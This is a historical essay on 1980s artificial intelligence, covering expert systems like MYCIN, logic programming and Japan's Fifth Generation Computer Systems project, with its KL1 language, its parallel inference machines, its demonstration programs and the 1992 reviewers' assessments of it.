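# The AI setbacks of the 1980s and the present wave: the Fifth Generation project, the Flight Telerobotic Servicer and what has changed since

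## Artificial intelligence at the start of the 1980s

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Governments and companies spent large sums on it in the 1980s, but by the early 1990s several of the best-known efforts had fallen short of what their backers had promised. One was Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a national programme that began in 1982 to build parallel computers (machines with many processors working at once) for logical inference. Another was the Flight Telerobotic Servicer, a two-armed robot for the space station that NASA, the US space agency, was planning. Work on it began in 1986 and stopped in 1991. At the time, most practical AI programs ran on rules that people had written by hand, whereas the systems in wide use today learn from examples.

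### Rules and networks

The characteristic AI product of the period was the expert system, a program that applies if-then rules taken from human specialists. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) describes its two main parts as a knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules of a subject, and a general inference engine, which applies them to a case. Buchanan, Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University developed one such system, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise physicians on which antibiotics to give a patient with a bacterial infection.

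One of MYCIN's rules, paraphrased from UT Austin's *Rule-Based Systems*, is that if an organism is gram-negative (it turns pink, not purple, in a standard dye test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, not a probability. It measures confidence on a scale where 1 means definite.

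Suppose a physician consults MYCIN about an unidentified infection. The program starts from its goal, identifying the organism, and searches for rules whose "then" part is relevant to that goal. It finds the *Bacteroides* rule, which needs three facts, and prompts the physician for them. She enters gram-negative with certainty 1.0, rod-shaped with 0.8 and anaerobic with 0.9. Under the procedure in UT Austin's *Rule Certainty Factors*, the program multiplies the lowest of these, 0.8, by the rule's own certainty of 0.6. This gives *Bacteroides* a certainty of 0.48, which another formula combines with the results of any other rules about the same organism.

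Working back from the goal to the data in this way is called backward chaining. If a needed fact is itself the conclusion of another rule, the program works back through that rule too, so short rules can join into long lines of reasoning. Forward chaining starts from known data and derives whatever follows from them.

Logic programming builds the same idea into a programming language. The programmer states facts and rules, and the computer derives the answers. If the programmer states that Ann is Ben's parent, that Ben is Clara's parent, and that a parent of a parent is a grandparent, the computer can derive that Ann is Clara's grandparent without being given a procedure for finding grandparents. Prolog is the best-known language of this kind.

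A neural network consists of nodes, each with a numerical value, and connections of varying strength between them, loosely modelled on the brain's neurons and synapses. Training sets these strengths, which are the network's parameters. To do MYCIN's job, a network would take in the laboratory findings as numbers and produce a diagnosis. A training procedure would compare its diagnoses with the correct ones over many recorded cases, adjusting the strengths slightly each time to reduce the error. Nobody would write down a rule that anaerobic rods suggest *Bacteroides*. Anything the network learned about them would be spread across its parameters, in a form that people find difficult or impossible to examine. Senator (2026) makes this point about today's large models in *Implications for AI Research*. By contrast, people can read an expert system's rules, and MYCIN could print out the reasoning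 behind its advice.

Few researchers in 1980 expected much of neural networks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown that a network with a single layer cannot compute even the "exclusive or", the function that gives yes when exactly one of two inputs is yes. Such results led many to suspect that networks would never be of real use, according to the Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024). The computers of the time were also too weak to run large networks. The physicist John Hopfield, whose 1982 work helped revive the subject, used a network of 30 nodes with 435 connections, fewer than 500 parameters in all. He tried 100 nodes, but that was too much for his computer. Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, can have more than a trillion parameters.

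### Why knowledge seemed the scarce ingredient

Early AI researchers had looked for general methods of problem solving that would work in any subject. By the late 1970s many had concluded that this approach was mistaken. Feigenbaum (1977) argued in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* that programs must instead be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". He reasoned that human beings are the best general problem solvers available, yet they perform weakly outside their own specialities, and a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. Skill therefore seemed to come mostly from specialists' knowledge of their subject and only a little from the power of their reasoning.

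Feigenbaum had a good example in PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease. His group took MYCIN, removed the rules about infections and kept the inference engine. They then worked through 100 cases with one lung specialist and wrote down 55 rules. Feigenbaum reported that none of these rules appeared in any medical textbook. On 150 further cases, the program's diagnoses agreed with expert ones roughly 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the team defined a match. The work took less than 50 hours with the specialist and under 20 person-weeks of the engineers' time. New knowledge alone had made the old engine useful for a new task, without a faster computer or a better method of inference. But interpreting a fixed set of lung measurements is a narrow task, and success at it is weak evidence about seeing, moving or understanding ordinary language.

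Feigenbaum called the work of extracting and writing down what specialists know "knowledge engineering". He had shortened the name from "epistemological engineering", a colleague's term that he found unpronounceable. The work was slow because, he said, specialists know more than they are aware of knowing. They could not simply dictate their rules, so an engineer had to draw the rules out by presenting them with one particular case after another. If intelligence depended on knowledge, and knowledge could be collected only this slowly, then the supply of written-down knowledge would limit what AI could do.

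Hans Moravec, then working on computer vision at Stanford, argued instead in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) that AI lacked computing power. He estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations a second, each on an image of a million points. The PDP-10, a standard research computer of the time, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this figure by a factor of ten because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture, but vision would still need the equivalent of some 100,000 PDP-10s. Moravec thought that this gap had distorted the whole field, because researchers spent their effort looking for efficient shortcuts that might not exist. He also thought that electronics could close the gap within a decade.

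Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, doubted nearly all of this. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), he replied that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and that existing computers could reach it if programmed well enough. He conceded that the shortest path might include the increase Moravec wanted. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled McCarthy's view as the orthodoxy of the time, along with his joke that the field was waiting for two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy wanted new theory and Feigenbaum wanted more of what specialists know, but neither believed that faster machines were the main need. Moravec's estimate rested on an analogy between neurons and computer operations that could easily be wrong by a large factor, but it gave researchers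 a way to test the question of hardware on later machines.

Researchers recognised early that hand-written knowledge had a weakness. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), McCarthy called expert systems brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limits. Such systems tend to fail abruptly on cases slightly outside those they were built for. Given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of the disease long before. A physician knows that the diarrhoea itself needs treatment, but MYCIN's knowledge base, which covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, had no entries for illness or death.

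### Two governments and their reasons

Japan's interest in AI came out of the industrial policy guided by its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). In March 1980 one of the ministry's advisory councils submitted a plan for the decade, the "1980s Vision". According to *Keynotes of the Japanese Economy and Trade Policy in the 1980s*, the council judged that Japan had caught up with Europe and the United States and now produced a tenth of the world's output. It reasoned that a country at the technical frontier, with few natural resources, could no longer grow by adopting what others had invented. It therefore wanted industries that depended on original research, and its suggestions included "fifth-generation computers", biotechnology, new materials and new energy. MITI started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology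 (ICOT) in Tokyo to run it. *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*, from the Information Processing Society of Japan's Computer Museum, records that the ministry also wanted Japan to be seen contributing to world science. Abroad, many took the project for an attempt to dominate the computer industry. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) argues that Feigenbaum deliberately encouraged this fear to win money for American AI, and points out that the Japanese plan included no commercial products. The United States, Britain and the European Community soon had large computing programmes of their own.

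In the United States the push for space robotics came from Congress. NASA was planning a permanently crewed space station, and a law of 18 July 1984 required it to set up an Advanced Technology Advisory Committee. The committee had until April 1985 to identify station systems that would advance automation and robotics beyond anything in existing spacecraft, and developing those systems was to account for at least 10 per cent of the station's cost. Legislators hoped for a more efficient station and also for "more productive industries here on Earth". The committee's chair quoted the law to a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Aaron Cohen* (Cohen, 1985), which listed among the preliminary goals for the first version of the station a mobile robot with several dextrous arms for inspecting and exchanging equipment. Cohen also reported the specialists' warning that, although many systems were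 ready or soon would be, the more flexible and autonomous ones needed substantial research first. Congress ordered the Flight Telerobotic Servicer two years after the 1984 law.

Both governments wanted more than a working machine. MITI wanted new industries and standing in world science, and Congress wanted better factories. A programme with such aims can deliver its hardware and still disappoint its funders.

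### What counts as failure

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and confidence in it fall sharply. The first came in the 1970s, after the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, cut contracts whose results had fallen far short of the researchers' promises. Toosi, Saboury and colleagues (2022), in *A Brief History of AI*, relate that the British government also reduced its support after a critical report by James Lighthill in 1973. Senator dates the second winter from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. While money was still plentiful, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) warned in *Expert Systems* that the terms "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" were feeding unrealistic expectations. Knowing that a winter occurred does not explain why a particular project disappointed, and people use "failure" for at least three different outcomes.

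In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two other founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The target proved reachable, but about three decades later than they predicted, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

A sponsor can also cancel a programme, as happened with the Flight Telerobotic Servicer. Technical trouble may lead to cancellation, but so may a budget cut or a change in the larger project that the machine was meant to serve, and the decision can come before anyone knows whether the machine would have worked.

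Finally, a product can work and still not be used. When physicians used MYCIN as its designers intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease. Yet McCarthy reported that by 1984 nobody had put it into routine use. Some specialists told him it would need a way to keep up with new drugs and newly discovered bacteria. Others objected that it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits. More generally, Senator says that medical systems of this type helped doctors so little because diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job.

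These outcomes needed different remedies. More computing power might have made the chess prediction come true sooner, but it would not have restored a cancelled budget or made MYCIN a bigger part of a physician's working day.

### From 1981 to 1993

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1981 | Japanese planners present the Fifth Generation project at an international conference in Tokyo in October. |
| 1982 | MITI starts the project, with ICOT to run it. Hopfield publishes his neural network. |
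| 1983 | The US Defense Department launches the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme that includes AI. |
| 1984 | Congress requires NASA to study robotics for the space station. |
| 1985 | NASA's advisory committee reports. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues publish the Boltzmann machine, a network that learns from examples. |
| 1986 | Work on the Flight Telerobotic Servicer begins. |
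| Late 1980s | The market for expert systems declines and the second AI winter sets in. |
| 1991 | The Flight Telerobotic Servicer programme ends. |
| 1992 | The Fifth Generation project reaches the end of its planned ten years. |
| 1993 | The Strategic Computing Initiative ends. |

Since then, learned networks have replaced hand-written rules in most of AI, and computer speed has grown by a larger factor than Moravec asked for. The obstacle may be gone if the projects of the 1980s failed because knowledge had to be written down by hand or because the machines were too slow. But faster computers would not fix the problem if sponsors promised too much, budgets changed, or working systems did not fit the jobs people do. Are the causes of those failures still present?

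## The Fifth Generation project: what was planned and built

MITI began planning the Fifth Generation project in 1979, three years before ICOT opened. At the ministry's request, the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body backed by government and industry, formed a committee to work out what computers Japan would need in the 1990s. Tohru Moto-oka, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. Its members came from universities, government laboratories, the public telephone corporation and manufacturers such as Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reprints a history of the project in which Koichi Furukawa, who sat on the committee's task group, recalled well over a hundred meetings.

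Engineers at the time counted computer generations by their components: vacuum tubes in the first, transistors in the second, integrated circuits in the third and very large integrated circuits in the fourth. The fifth was to differ in how it worked. It would use many processors at once, and its basic operation would be drawing a conclusion from stored knowledge instead of doing arithmetic.

### The 1981 plan

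The committee published its proposals in JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981). It expected the new computers to raise productivity in farming, fishing and public services, save energy and help Japan cope with an ageing population. It argued that existing machines were unsuited to these tasks because their designers had always aimed at fast numerical calculation.

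The proposed computer had three main parts. An inference machine would replace the central processor, and a knowledge base machine would replace memory and files. An "intelligent interface" would replace keyboards and printouts with speech, pictures and ordinary language. A user would describe a problem, and the computer would write the program to solve it. A logic programming language would connect the hardware to the software.

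The committee measured the speed of the inference machine in logical inferences per second (LIPS), where one inference is a single step such as "all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal". It estimated that an ordinary computer needed 100 to 1,000 instructions per inference, and that the machines of 1981 ran at 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS. The target was 100 million to 1 billion LIPS, at least a thousand times the speed of the fastest 1981 machines. The committee expected the increase to come partly from chips with ten million transistors, which it thought would be available around 1990, and partly from running many processors in parallel.

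It also set targets for what the computers should be able to do:

| Area | Midway target | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | 2,000 rules and 1 million data items | 20,000 rules and 100 million data items |
| Machine translation | 5,000 words | 100,000 words, 90 per cent accuracy, at most 30 per cent of the cost of human translation |
| Question answering | 2,000 words and 1,000 rules | At least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules, in several professional fields |
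| Typewriter operated by voice | Several hundred to several thousand words | About 10,000 words, with automatic correction of errors |
| Recognising speakers | 50 to 60 people | Several hundred people |
| Picture storage | About 10,000 items | 100,000 items, each found in a tenth of a second on average |
| The board game Go | Amateur "subgrade 10" | Amateur "grade 1" |

The targets for rules and stored pictures are easy to check by counting, but the 90 per cent target for translation is much harder to check because it has no unit. A text with nine out of ten words right may be unreadable, whereas one with nine out of ten sentences right needs only light editing. The committee meant human editors to deal with the remaining 10 per cent.

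The target of 20,000 rules was very large for its time, when Feigenbaum's lung program had only 55. Keeping that many rules consistent would be difficult, and the committee's midway goals included a mechanism for removing inconsistencies. Its final goals for the knowledge base included learning by "inductive inference", or deriving general rules from particular examples. The committee set no numerical target for learning, although a computer that learned its own rules would have removed much of the need for knowledge engineering.

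By the end of 1981 the goals had narrowed. According to Furukawa, the committee proposed to MITI that the project develop the hardware and software technology for such computers and build a prototype with a thousand processors, running at 100 million to 1 billion LIPS. He does not list translation, speech or Go among the proposals.

### Money and staff

The plan allowed ten years, in three stages. MITI later added an eleventh so that ICOT could evaluate and improve the finished system. The ministry paid for all of it and had to negotiate each year's money with the Ministry of Finance. Furukawa gives these amounts:

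| Stage | Fiscal years | Budget | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | About ¥8 billion | Basic technology |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | About ¥22 billion | Small and medium-sized subsystems |
| Final | 1989–92 | About ¥25 billion | The complete prototype |

The total agrees with the ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) that Ishikawa (1993) reports in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. Some sources give a slightly higher figure of almost ¥57 billion, which probably includes a two-year follow-on project. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) puts the cost of that project at ¥1.3 billion a year.

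The best figure for public spending on the project is about ¥54 billion, or a little over $400 million at Ishikawa's rate of 130 yen to the dollar. Some later accounts put the cost at more than $1 billion, but ¥54 billion would equal $1 billion only at about 54 yen to the dollar, and the dollar never fell below 100 yen while the project ran. Anything the manufacturers spent themselves would be additional.

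Estimates of the project's staff differ because some cover only ICOT. Ishikawa's figure of around 100 young engineers is close to Uchida's count of 90 people at ICOT in fiscal 1991. Another 500 worked on the project that year at manufacturers and software houses under contract. Most ICOT researchers were on loan from these companies and were expected to return after a few years. By 1993 about 30 people from the project had moved to major universities.

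### From Prolog to KL1

ICOT began with Prolog. The family from the earlier example, with another child added, looks like this in the language:

```
parent(ann, david).
parent(ann, ben).
parent(ben, clara).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first three lines are facts. The last line is the grandparent rule. Capital letters stand for unknowns, `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and".

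Suppose a user asks for a grandchild of Ann. Prolog applies the rule and first looks for a child of Ann. It reads the facts from the top, finds David, and moves to the second condition, a child of David. There is none, so Prolog goes back to its most recent choice, drops David as the value of Y and tries the next possibility, Ben. This return is called backtracking. Ben has a child, Clara, so Prolog answers "Clara". Prolog carries out this search automatically.

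Backtracking suits a single processor, which makes one choice at a time and can undo its choices in reverse order. Several processors could explore the alternatives at the same time, with one assuming that Y is David and another that Y is Ben. But each would need its own copy of everything decided so far, and in a large problem the number of copies can grow exponentially. The processors could also divide the conditions of a rule among themselves, but here both conditions contain Y. While one processor settles on David, the other may find that Ben is Clara's parent and settle on Ben. They must then compare results, and if they disagree, every processor that has built on the rejected choice must undo its work. This is harder in programs that control equipment or print results, because some of their actions, such as printing a page, cannot be undone.

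Furukawa described this lack of concurrency (the ability to do several things at once) as a serious problem inherent in Prolog. ICOT's researchers studied two languages that avoided it, Keith Clark and Steve Gregory's Relational Language and Ehud Shapiro's Concurrent Prolog. Kazunori Ueda then designed a simpler one at ICOT called Guarded Horn Clauses. (A Horn clause is a rule like those in Prolog, with one conclusion and any number of conditions.) ICOT based its own language, KL1, on Guarded Horn Clauses, whose invention Furukawa considered the most important achievement behind the project's success.

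In Guarded Horn Clauses, a vertical bar divides the right-hand side of each rule into a guard, which is a test, and a body, which is a set of tasks. When a task arises, the system checks which rules fit it and pass their tests. If the information needed for a test has not arrived yet, the task waits. As soon as one rule passes, the system commits to it and permanently discards the others. It then starts all the tasks in the body, which can run at the same time.

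The following program joins two lists:

```
append([], Y, Z)    :- true | Z = Y.
append([A|X], Y, Z) :- true | Z = [A|Z1], append(X, Y, Z1).
```

The sign `[]` is an empty list, and `[A|X]` is a list whose first item is A and whose remainder is X. The guard `true` always passes, so the form of the first list alone determines which rule applies. If the first list is empty, the result is simply the second list. Otherwise the result begins with A, and the program still has to join the remainder X to the second list. Joining [1,2] to [3] takes three steps:

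```
append([1,2], [3], R)     second rule     R  = [1|R1]
append([2],   [3], R1)    second rule     R1 = [2|R2]
append([],    [3], R2)    first rule      R2 = [3]
```

Combining the pieces gives R = [1,2,3]. Each line of the trace is one "reduction", the unit ICOT used to measure the speed of its parallel machines.

Now suppose that a second task has to double every number in R. Once the first step has established that R begins with 1, the second task can produce 2 while the first task is still working. If it reaches R1 before R1 has a value, it waits. A variable can receive a value only once, so neither task can change something the other has already read. The programmer therefore does not have to work out in advance which task will finish first, which is usually the hardest part of parallel programming. KL1 also kept the assignment of tasks to processors separate from the meaning of the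 program, so programmers could move work around to gain speed without changing the answer.

The price of commitment becomes clear when the family is rewritten in the new style:

```
child(ann, C) :- true | C = david.
child(ann, C) :- true | C = ben.
child(ben, C) :- true | C = clara.
grandchild(X, Z) :- true | child(X, Y), child(Y, Z).
```

To find a grandchild of Ann, the system must first find a child of Ann. Two rules fit, and it may commit to either. If it chooses Ben, it finds Clara. If it chooses David, it looks for a child of David, finds no rule that fits, and fails, even though Ann has a grandchild. It cannot go back to Ben. The programmer must write the search explicitly to be sure of finding Clara, for instance by collecting all of Ann's children in a list and starting a separate task for each. Those tasks can run in parallel, but the language no longer organises the search. JIPDEC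 had wanted a language for "trial-and-error logical inferences" in 1981. ICOT's KL1 was a good language for parallel computers, but its users had to program the trial and error themselves.

### The machines

ICOT first built a single-processor workstation, the Personal Sequential Inference machine, or PSI. It ran an extended form of Prolog, and ICOT wrote its entire operating system in the same language. The first model's processor filled more than ten circuit boards, while the second model's filled three. Furukawa reports that the speed of a single processor quadrupled every three years.

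In the intermediate stage, ICOT connected PSI processors to form its first parallel machine, the Multi-PSI. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported a plan for a machine with 64 processor boards and a speed of 2 million LIPS by March 1989. Researchers used the Multi-PSI to develop KL1 programs and an operating system called PIMOS, which they wrote entirely in KL1. PIMOS allocated memory and processors, and its tools showed programmers how evenly the work was spread.

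The final machines were the Parallel Inference Machines, or PIM. ICOT and the manufacturers built five models to compare different ways of connecting processors. *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* gives their maximum sizes, from which the total memory follows:

| Model | Processors | Connection | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIM/p | 512 | 64 clusters of 8, in a hypercube | 16 GB |
| PIM/m | 256 | Two-dimensional grid | 20 GB |
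| PIM/c | 256 | 32 clusters of 8, joined by a central switch | 5 GB |
| PIM/k | 16 | One cluster in four groups | 1 GB |
| PIM/i | 16 | 2 clusters of 8 | 0.64 GB |

Processors in the same cluster share a memory and can exchange data quickly, but they have to send messages to reach processors in other clusters. In PIM/p's hypercube, each cluster links directly to six others, so a message between any two of the 64 clusters crosses at most six links.

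The plan called for a prototype with a thousand processors, but the largest single machine had about half that many. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* gives a figure of about 1,000 "in total", and the five models together have 1,056.

*Parallel Inference System*, ICOT's description of its machines, gives speeds of 300,000 to 600,000 reductions a second for one PIM/p or PIM/m processor and approximately 250 million for a full PIM/p. If one reduction counts as one logical inference, the full PIM/p reached two and a half times the lower end of the 1981 target of 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS), and a quarter of the upper end. Furukawa put the speed of each PIM processor at around two and a half times that of a Multi-PSI processor. *Report on ICOT*, an outside review from 1992, also states that the project had reached 100 million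 LIPS.

ICOT's figures for PIM/p and PIM/m come from `append`, the two-line program traced above. It is close to the best case for such a machine because each step is short, the right rule is obvious from the first item, and nothing has to wait for another processor. The figure for the full machine is also very close to the speed of one processor multiplied by 512, which assumes that all of them always have work to do. Real programs spend time sending messages and waiting for data. Kumon and Hatazawa (1994), in *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines*, also tested the machines with other programs and found that one called "life" gave quite different results from `append`.

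A machine that makes many inferences per second can still be slow to solve a problem if its program makes unnecessary ones. One standard test for logic programming systems reverses a list by reversing everything after the first item and then using `append` to put that item at the end. For a list of 30 items, this takes 496 inferences. A better program, which moves the items one at a time onto a new list, needs about 32. The first program would need a machine with about 15 times the LIPS to finish as quickly. Speed also can't make up for missing knowledge, so MYCIN would have given the same bad advice about cholera even at 250 million LIPS.

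The machines' advantage over ordinary computers was brief. In 1992 the outside reviewer found that ICOT's special processors still ran KL1 faster than standard ones, and that no more suitable machine was available. In November 1993 ICOT released KLIC, a program that translates KL1 into C, which almost any computer can run. Using KLIC, a Sun workstation reached 2 million LIPS and one from Digital Equipment Corporation reached 3.7 million, according to Uchida. A single ordinary processor was now three to twelve times as fast as one in a PIM. Some of the gain may have come from better translation of the programs rather than from the hardware. Kumon and Hatazawa could examine this possibility because the core of KLIC also ran on PIM/p. A PIM still had hundreds of processors connected by a fast network, whereas KLIC's parallel version relied on general-purpose software to pass messages.

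ICOT had begun giving its software away in August 1992, but most of it would run only on the project's own machines, which few people outside the project had. The follow-on project of 1993 to 1995 used KLIC to move the main programs to ordinary workstations. By late 1994 more than 2,100 people had copied over 12,000 files, and dozens of universities had used KLIC to teach parallel programming. These figures are good evidence of academic interest, but they don't measure how many people went on to use the programs in their work.

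### The demonstration programs

By the final stage, ICOT and its partners were working on about 20 parallel applications, including programs for designing chips and scheduling jobs. One of the most successful was the Model Generation Theorem Prover (MGTP), whose best-known results concern mathematical objects called quasigroups.

A quasigroup of size n is a square table filled with n symbols so that each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column, as in a sudoku without the boxes. Mathematicians write a∗b for the entry in row a and column b. In an "idempotent" quasigroup, a∗a is always a, so the diagonal reads 1, 2, 3 and so on. It is hard to determine for which sizes such a table can also satisfy an extra equation. Researchers have studied, for example, the equation ((b∗a)∗b)∗b = a for every choice of a and b.

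Size 3 can be settled by hand. The diagonal contains 1, 2 and 3. The entry 1∗2 must be 3, because 1 is already in its row and 2 is already in its column. The same reasoning fills the rest of the table, so any two different symbols give the third. Now let a be 1 and b be 2. Then 2∗1 is 3, 3∗2 is 1, and 1∗2 is 3. The equation holds only if the final result is 1, so no table of size 3 satisfies it. A suitable table does exist at size 5.

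In larger tables the rules often leave several possible values for an entry. MGTP then makes a copy of the partly filled table for each value and continues filling in all the copies, dropping any that breaks a rule. Each completed copy is an example of the quasigroup. If every copy fails, MGTP has proved that none exists. Different processors can work on different copies with little communication, which makes the task well suited to parallel machines. However, some copies fail at once while others lead to enormous searches, and nobody can predict which, so MGTP had to assign work to processors while it was running. Its programmers had to write this search themselves, since KL1 does not backtrack.

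MGTP ran more than 200 times as fast on a PIM with 256 processors as on a single processor, so the processors spent most of their time on useful work. Uchida dates the first such results to late 1991 and calls them the first clear evidence that the system could handle a large AI problem. Across its applications, ICOT reported speeds "several dozens to hundreds" of times that of a single processor. These ratios measure how well a program divides its work among processors. Because they compare a PIM only with one of its own processors, they do not show whether a PIM would be faster than another computer running the best program for the same problem.

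*Report on ANU/ICOT Cooperation*, on joint work with the Australian National University (ANU), compares a combined theorem prover based on MGTP with Otter, an American prover. The combined prover, running on ICOT's third PSI workstation, was about four times as fast as Otter on a Sun Sparcstation 1. Both the program and the computer differed, so the result cannot show how much of the advantage came from each.

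MGTP produced new mathematical results. In *Automatic Generation of Some Results in Finite Algebra*, Fujita, Slaney and Bennett (1993) used it on the Parallel Inference Machines to study seven quasigroup problems, several of which had been open. CSPLib, an online collection of test problems for search programs, lists the questions that MGTP and other programs settled, but does not separate the results by program. For the equation above, these programs showed that no idempotent quasigroup exists at sizes 9 and 10 or at any size from 12 to 16.

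Special inference hardware may not have been necessary for these discoveries. Slaney, Fujita and Stickel (1995), in *Automated reasoning and exhaustive search*, gave a series of quasigroup problems to MGTP and to two programs from outside the project, DDPP and FINDER. All three solved previously open problems. The researchers also checked the programs' results against each other, which matters when a proof consists of a search too long for anyone to read. The results are strong evidence that computers could do useful mathematics by exhaustive search, but weaker evidence for the larger plan, because a quasigroup problem has a few exact rules and needs no knowledge of the world.

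Law needs a great deal of such knowledge. ICOT's legal reasoning program, HELIC-II, took the facts of a criminal case and tried to derive every judgment that a court might reach. One part compared the case with earlier ones, and another applied rules from the penal code, using MGTP as its engine. Parallel processing made both faster. In the follow-on project, researchers began extending the program to simulate a debate between prosecutor and defence. They found that they needed many more written cases and rules, so knowledge engineering was again the slow step. This work required legal expertise, so they had to work with lawyers. Uchida reports that a "culture gap" made this harder to arrange than cooperation with biologists, and he considered the ultimate goal still very far away.

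The biologists brought problems that depended less on written expertise. One ICOT program aligned the sequences of related proteins, inserting gaps where necessary so that matching parts lined up. Biologists use such alignments to infer which parts of a protein matter and how proteins are related. The program scored possible alignments and searched for the best, and researchers repeatedly improved its speed on a PIM. The follow-on project also tried predicting protein structure with hidden Markov models, which are statistical models usually fitted to examples. Uchida called some of the results interesting.

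ICOT chose many of these applications to test its prototype. That is a reasonable way to evaluate a computer, but it leaves out most of what a user would want to know. A lawyer would ask how often HELIC-II missed a possible judgment, how it handled a badly described case, and who would update it when the law changed. Uchida gives no error rate for it, and a successful demonstration shows only that the program works on the cases demonstrated.

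The gap between the demonstrations and the 1981 targets is larger. ICOT's 1992 list of achievements includes KL1, PIMOS, the Parallel Inference Machines, a database system, MGTP and the legal program. It has no figures for the accuracy or cost of translation, the number of spoken words recognised or the strength of a Go program. Researchers did work on language, and Furukawa mentions DUALS, an experimental system for understanding it. But ICOT's overview still listed natural language processing as a future application of its technology.

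## How reviewers and economists judged the Fifth Generation project

ICOT presented its results at an international conference in Tokyo in the first week of June 1992. On 3 June it also held a closed workshop there, where ten foreign scientists each had ten minutes to give their opinion of the project. The audience included officials from MITI, which had funded the project. ICOT then collected 17 written reports from foreign specialists. Most of the specialists praised the science, but they also described a technology that almost nobody outside the project was using.

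### Who the reviewers were

Kazuhiro Fuchi, the director of ICOT's research centre, chaired the workshop. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) describes the foreign guests as scientists who had cooperated with the project and encouraged it, and says the organisers also wanted to thank them. Many had close ties to ICOT. Keith Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, declared a "vested interest". He was one of the inventors of the family of languages to which KL1 belongs, had helped persuade ICOT to adopt it in 1983, and believed he owed his professorship to the interest the project had aroused. Wolfgang Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, admitted that readers might consider him biased because he had shared Fuchi's vision since 1979. Evan Tick, who wrote *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992), had worked at ICOT for a year on an American grant.

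Ehud Shapiro (1992), who designed Concurrent Prolog, wrote that the workshop seemed like "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the MITI officials. Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" praised the project one after another and urged the ministry to keep ICOT open. He added that, as far as he knew, they had not coordinated their talks, so perhaps their opinions were sensible after all.

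A few reviewers were further removed from ICOT's research. Alain Michard, who wrote *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (1992), specialized in user interfaces and had never dealt with ICOT's researchers before. Michael McRobbie, who wrote *Report on ANU/ICOT Cooperation*, did not feel competent to judge ICOT's research in detail.

Most of the reviewers worked in the field that the project had made prominent, and they wanted its funding to continue, so their general praise is weak evidence. Their criticisms carry more weight, particularly when a reviewer criticized something he had helped create.

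### Their verdicts

Bibel pointed out that the verdict depends on the kind of judge. An accountant would use the 1981 report as a checklist. Bibel thought this meaningless for basic research, although he believed the project had met its core targets. A journalist would compare the results with what the public had expected. An economist would have to call the project a total failure for the time being, because its economic impact was "probably close to zero". Bibel judged it as a scientist, by asking how the world differed from one without the project, and on that basis called it "an outstanding success".

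Bibel's best evidence was PIMOS, the operating system. Many computer scientists had thought logic unsuitable for operating systems, which have to keep track of things that change, such as which programs are running. ICOT had written about 133,000 lines of PIMOS in KL1, and it worked. Bibel also claimed that logic speeds up software development by "orders of magnitude", but he had much less support for this. He cited no fair test in which equally skilled teams did the same task, some using KL1 and some a conventional language.

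David Warren wrote the most critical of the detailed reports, *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, but even he considered the project "a considerable success". When it began, the best Prolog systems ran at 40,000 logical inferences per second. ICOT had since passed 100 million, at least 2,500 times as many. Warren cautioned that an inference in KL1 does slightly less than one in Prolog. He also wanted ICOT to compare its applications with the best conventional programs.

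Rick Stevens gave the plainest answers in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* (1992). He worked in the United States at Argonne National Laboratory, which had a joint project with ICOT.

| Question | Stevens's answer |
|---|---|
| Can one build a whole computing system on logic programming and make it useful for applications? | Yes |
| Is it so much easier to use that people will switch immediately? | No |
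| Does special hardware run knowledge-based systems faster than general-purpose hardware? | No |
| Can these methods serve a variety of application areas? | Probably yes |
| Will the world adopt them as a major alternative to the usual ways of writing non-numerical software? | Probably no |
| Will they affect society as much as numerical computing did in the 1950s and 1960s? | Too early to tell |
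| Did the project give Japan new visibility in computer science? | Absolutely yes |

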